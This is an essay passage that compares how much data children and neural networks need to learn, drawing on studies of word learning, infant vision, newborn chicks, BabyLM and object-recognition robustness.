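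Sutskever accepted evolution as the explanation for some skills. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with excellent priors for both. But our distant ancestors did not write software. If people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, he argued, the reason is probably a better method of learning rather than a complicated inherited prior. He said he had ideas about what the method was but could not discuss them.

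The claim is about learning rather than current performance, as Sutskever agreed that models already beat the average person at mathematics and programming. It has become harder to assess since then, because GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median human tester. However, that count leaves out everything the model learned beforehand. The argument also depends on how much experience people have, and on whether evolution contributed as little to mathematical ability as the argument assumes.

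### Words heard and words read

*Growing Up in a Digital World* reports recordings of the speech around 84 two-year-olds. The adults near them spoke an average of 17,267 words a day, ranging from 4,228 to 34,418. At that average, a child would hear 6.3 million words a year and about 113 million by age 18. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) cites a lower figure of 13,000 words a day, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the total by age 12 at between 24 and 84 million.

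Developers of leading models rarely publish how much text they use for training. A public list of training sets, the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, gives a figure of up to 18 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) for Alibaba's 2024 model Qwen 2.5. If that text were all ordinary English, it would be about 13.5 trillion words, or 120,000 times as many as the average child would hear by age 18.

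This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns law, chemistry and many languages. It is more informative to ask how much a learner gains from each extra hour of speech. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 young children could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word are

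odds = constant × age^κ,

where the constant depends on the child and the word. If every hour of speech counted equally, κ would be 1. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children were between 10.6 and 13.3. Take a word that a child has a 50% chance of saying at 20 months. With κ at 1, the chance at 22 months would be 52%. With κ at 10.6, it is 73%.

Frank also trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' values of κ clustered around 1, which means that, unlike children, they did not get faster at learning words. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child can learn "ibex" on a trip to the zoo.

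Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, which could explain some of the acceleration. They may also get better at learning words as they learn more of them, since a child who knows all the other words in a sentence can often guess what the new one means. Frank's evidence cannot separate these causes, and parents' reports partly measure how well a child can speak.

Large models eventually learn to pick up new words from a prompt, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) cites research in which the internal mechanism for this developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 17 to 33 times as much language as the average child hears by age 18.

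### What the word count leaves out

Children also see, touch things and talk with people who answer. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has popularised a calculation that turns the comparison around. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them. If each carries ten bytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 17,000 hours has received

2,000,000 × 10 × 17,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes.

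Qwen 2.5's training tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 7 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has had about 17 times as much data. This ratio depends heavily on the assumed rate per fibre, and at one byte a second the child would have had less than twice as much.

Much of what children see is also the same few rooms and faces, and they may learn far less from a byte of it than from a byte of text. Children born blind still learn to talk, often with little delay, so sight cannot be what makes up for the trillions of words that children never encounter. Blind children do have touch, movement and conversation, which the calculation leaves out.

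### What evolution could have supplied

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals are born with most of the abilities they need. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning from examples. On this view, training a network from random parameters has to replace both evolution and learning within a lifetime, so it is misleading to compare the network's data with what one child experiences.

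But an inherited prior has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has about 10^14 connections. That leaves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection, so the genome cannot specify them individually and must contain compact rules for growing them. Zador called this the *genomic bottleneck*. Convolutional networks save parameters in a similar way by reusing their filters.

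Zador and Sutskever disagree less once the bottleneck is taken into account. Sutskever said that evolution may have supplied "a small amount of the most useful information possible". A better method of learning is itself a kind of prior, and evolution presumably found it. It is still disputed whether the inherited part is specific to skills such as seeing or helps people learn almost anything.

Mathematics was Sutskever's evidence for the second possibility, but it seems to reuse some older abilities. Six-month-old babies can tell 8 dots from 16. The Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact words for numbers above about five, can compare large groups of dots well but struggle with exact subtraction. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of professional mathematicians as they judged advanced mathematical statements. The task mainly activated regions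 that also respond to numbers and simple sums, rather than those that process language.

A rough sense of quantity falls far short of algebra, so this doesn't refute Sutskever, but it does mean that a recent skill can rest on an old prior. People also invented mathematical notation for other people to use, and presumably dropped systems that pupils found too hard. The premise that people learn mathematics quickly and reliably describes gifted students better than whole classes. One hour a day for 180 days a year over twelve years is 2,160 hours of lessons, and many people still leave school unsure about fractions.

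Sutskever's other example was a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. But a teenager has already spent some 80,000 waking hours watching objects move, and new drivers crash much more often per mile than experienced ones. Sutskever anticipated part of this objection. He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, after seeing little besides his parents' house. Even so, a five-year-old has had years of visual experience, and experiments on animals and people show that vision depends on it.

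### Seeing takes practice

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on kittens raised in the dark. They put pairs of kittens in a lit, striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around while bars and chains moved the other in a small gondola, so both saw much the same thing. The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid a steep drop. The kittens in the gondolas did not, although they recovered after a couple of days of moving freely in the light. To learn these responses, the kittens had to connect what they saw with their own movements as well as see the right images.

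Some people are born with cataracts so dense that they see only light and dark. In India, the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha and his colleagues have studied patients who had such cataracts removed years later. Soon after surgery, five young patients could match shapes by sight alone or by touch alone, but did little better than chance when picking out by sight a shape they had just felt. Those the researchers could retest improved within days or weeks. Other patients who gained sight late saw too many objects in a picture, for example counting the overlap between two squares as a third object. Movement helped them see which parts belonged together.

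Lu and colleagues cite research in which children could still have trouble recognising how parts are arranged long after cataract surgery.

Some aspects of vision do not need practice, however. Sinha's team also found that newly sighted children fell for two classic illusions of length almost immediately, so those illusions do not require years of looking at perspective. Deprivation studies are also hard to interpret, because a patient's difficulties may reflect more than missing data. A brain that receives no images for years may deteriorate or put its visual areas to other uses.

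### Chicks and transformers with the same view

Researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees without keeping it in the dark. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) built on an experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single virtual object, which turned through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle and another showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks tend to stay near the first thing they see, so the time they spent by each screen showed whether they recognised the familiar object. They recognised it from all 11 new ranges of angles, even though turning the object could change the image more than replacing it with the unfamiliar one.

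Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine, recorded 80,000 images from a camera that moved around like a chick's head, and trained vision transformers on them from scratch, without labels. The training made each network's descriptions of images from the same 300 milliseconds more similar to each other than to those of other images. This builds in the assumption that an animal usually sees the same thing from one moment to the next.

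The transformers did at least as well as the chicks on the main test. Pandey and colleagues concluded that transformers need no more data than newborn brains. They estimate that a chick's brain processes an image every tenth of a second, so with twelve waking hours a day it gets

12 × 3,600 × 10 ≈ 430,000 images

on its first day, or more than five times the network's whole training set.

The comparison favoured the networks in one respect. To have them identify the objects, the researchers trained a final layer on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, while the chicks had no such training. When the labelled pictures came from only one range, the networks still did well above chance, and a version without any labels also beat chance. A convolutional network scored about 7% higher than the best transformer, so the stronger spatial prior probably still helped.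 The task was also narrow, with two objects in an almost empty room. The results show that a fairly general learner can recognise an object from new angles after very limited experience, but not that it can learn everything a chick can.

### Networks on a child's diet

Human children live in much messier surroundings, and researchers can record some of what they see with head-mounted cameras. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), Vong and colleagues (2024) pioneered the training of models on such video and the speech in it. They used CLIP's method to train a network on 61 hours of video from a single child. The network could match a word to the right one of four pictures from the child's own video about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to about 35% on pictures from elsewhere that showed objects on plain backgrounds. A network can therefore learn the meanings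 of some words from a small part of one child's experience, but it generalises them much less well than a child would.

A different training objective lets a network learn more from similar video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fill in a video frame from a tenth of its patches and a complete frame from less than half a second earlier. The complete frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches mainly show how things have moved.

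After training, a short program can use these patches to test what the network has learned. To find the outline of a cup, the program shifts one patch of the cup and has the network predict the resulting picture. The pixels that move with the patch belong to the cup.

Aw and colleagues trained this network on 868 hours of video from 34 children, or about three months of waking life. It identified which of two points was further away with more than 90% accuracy, and tracked moving points almost as well as networks trained on labelled examples of that task. When trained on only 132 hours from one child, it did about as well on most tests.

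Changing the objective so that equal parts of both frames were hidden made the same architecture do much worse after training on the same video. V-JEPA2, a leading video model, was nearly perfect on a test of simple physical events when trained on its usual data, but not when trained on the children's video. The amount of data a network needs therefore depends on its prior.

Aw and colleagues describe their network as a compromise between nature and nurture. The architecture, the learning rule and the programs that query the network are built in, and are short enough to fit through Zador's bottleneck. The network learns everything else from the video. But it does not learn the names or categories of objects, and it cannot keep track of an object that goes out of sight.

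### A hundred million words

The BabyLM Challenge does something similar for language. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. In the 2025 round, Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on vastly more text. All the entries fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks, and on everyday knowledge they did little better than guessing. A related study found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

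*Baby Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained on the speech that individual children heard. More data improved the models' grammar at an acceptable rate but did less for their grasp of meaning and of the world. One would expect this if children learn grammar largely from speech but learn about the world largely through direct experience.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on 100,000 words from different numbers of children's homes. Models trained on speech from more homes were better at predicting new speech from a mixture of homes, but showed no clear difference in grammar.

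Many BabyLM entrants tried to imitate childhood by putting the simplest text first, but the most successful entries changed the architecture or the training objective. The 2025 round also let models practise with a larger model that corrected or scored their writing. Models trained this way generally did worse than those that had only read text. A language model marking exercises is a poor substitute for a parent, so this result is weak evidence about how much conversation helps children. In February, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which added Dutch and Chinese.

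### Starting with blurred vision

The order of experience seems to matter more in vision. Newborns see a blurred world with weak contrast and little colour, and their sight takes years to mature. Lu and colleagues imitated this by altering ordinary training pictures. The pictures first looked roughly as they would to a newborn, and over the course of training they gradually became as clear as they are to a 25-year-old.

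Researchers tested an ordinary ResNet-50, trained on 1.5 million pictures, on hybrid pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 34% matched the shape. The strongest version of the visual diet raised this share to 90%, about the same as for children aged four to six. A milder version raised it to 70% and also raised ordinary accuracy from 63% to 65%. The network relied less on shape when the researchers presented the same mixture of blurred and clear pictures in random order.

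Contrast mattered more than sharpness. Gradually improving contrast alone raised the share of shape choices to 73%, while gradually reducing blur alone raised it to only 41%. Low contrast hides faint detail and leaves mostly the overall form. The diet also helped networks handle corrupted pictures and some adversarial attacks. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) likewise found that networks coped better with corrupted pictures after training on video with infant-like colour, sharpness and timing.

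These networks received less information than usual and generalised better, so the benefit cannot come from wider coverage. The diet works as a prior by making rules based on fine texture useless early in training. Cataract patients who first see at the age of ten, for example, miss the newborn's blurred stage, which may explain part of their lasting difficulties. But networks trained on the diet still perform worse than people. On a test with abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes, the best of them found 36% of the shapes and an ordinary ResNet-50 found 9%, while people find such shapes easily.

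### Robust by the age of four

If people's robustness came from seeing a huge number of images, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Some pictures had black and white specks and others had warped outlines. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then pointed to one of 16 categories.

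The youngest children, aged four to six, made more mistakes than adults even on clear pictures, many of them in a few categories. They recognised only 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but were nearly as good as adults at cars and aeroplanes. Relative to their own performance on clear pictures, they lost about as much accuracy as adults when the researchers added specks, and only a little more when the outlines were warped. They clearly beat networks trained on ImageNet.

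Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images the children had seen. If every eye movement counts as a new image, which probably gives far too high a total, those aged 13 to 15 had seen 779 million. The one network that matched this group had processed 7.2 billion images in training, counting repeats. At a more cautious rate of one image per second, a five-year-old has seen 75 to 80 million.

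The result depends on how one counts images. A network trained on 14 million different pictures was about as robust as a child of six or seven, who has seen at least that many images if we count one per second. The network saw its pictures many times, but a child also sees the same scenes repeatedly. However, Huber and colleagues chose some of the most robust networks available for the amount of training data used, so most others would have compared worse.

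The study supports Sutskever's view that people need less data to become robust. But its youngest children were four and had already spent about 17,000 hours seeing, so it cannot show how much of their robustness was present at birth. The chick and kitten experiments suggest that the early months matter a great deal, and the later years may then mostly add new categories.

### When people leave their own training distribution

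People's skills also depend on familiar patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, who then rebuilt them from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others. Later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, possibly because these boards contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

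The effects of training can be just as specific. In a study by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, a student practised for about 230 hours and learned to repeat 79 digits after hearing them once. He was a keen runner, and he remembered many groups of digits as running times. He could still repeat only about six letters.

Even a change of setting can make people worse at a skill they have already learned. In a 1985 study, Terezinha Carraher and her colleagues bought fruit and snacks from five young street vendors in Brazil. The children calculated 98% of the prices correctly. When the researchers later gave them the same calculations as bare sums, they got 37% right.

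People can also fail to apply something they have just read. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how to destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. The students had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. The same idea works for the tumour if several weak rays meet there. Only about 30% of the students thought of this without a hint, but roughly three quarters did after being told that the story might help.

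These failures resemble those of language models that solve a common cipher but not a rare one. However, the chess master still does as well as a beginner on a random board, whereas Del Río and colleagues' network, which had learned shapes in only eight colours, did far worse than guessing when the colours changed. People seem to have more general abilities to fall back on when a specialised skill stops working. Sutskever's claim is therefore better supported for everyday perception and for learning something new than for the transfer of expert skills, which is often poor in people too.

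### Making the comparison fair

Some differences between people and models come from the test itself. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so Huber and colleagues grouped its classes into broad categories that a child would know. They also limited how long people saw each picture, because a standard image network processes it in only one pass. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should give people and models the same limits. For example, if a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, people should too. Otherwise the test may measure how people and models have to answer rather than what they can recognise.

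A fair test also has to be equally unfamiliar to people and networks. Images covered in black and white specks are new to a child and to a network trained on clear photographs, but web training data includes plenty of noisy pictures. Silhouettes, on which networks still did badly in 2026, may be more familiar to people, who see shadows and figures against the light every day.

The hardest part of comparing people with networks is deciding what counts as experience. If evolution counts as part of human learning, then a network's total should include the many designs that engineers tried before settling on its architecture. Researchers can avoid this question by giving people and models the same few examples of something new and comparing how fast they improve. Lake and Baroni did this with invented languages, and ARC-AGI-3 does it with games. Such tests measure how well people and models learn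 now, whatever the source of their priors, which is often all an engineer needs to know.

They cannot show whether people start life with a better method of learning, as Sutskever believes. Testing that would require giving a newborn and an untrained network the same experience from the first day. No one can ethically raise a child that way, so experiments on animals such as Pandey and colleagues' chicks are the closest substitute.
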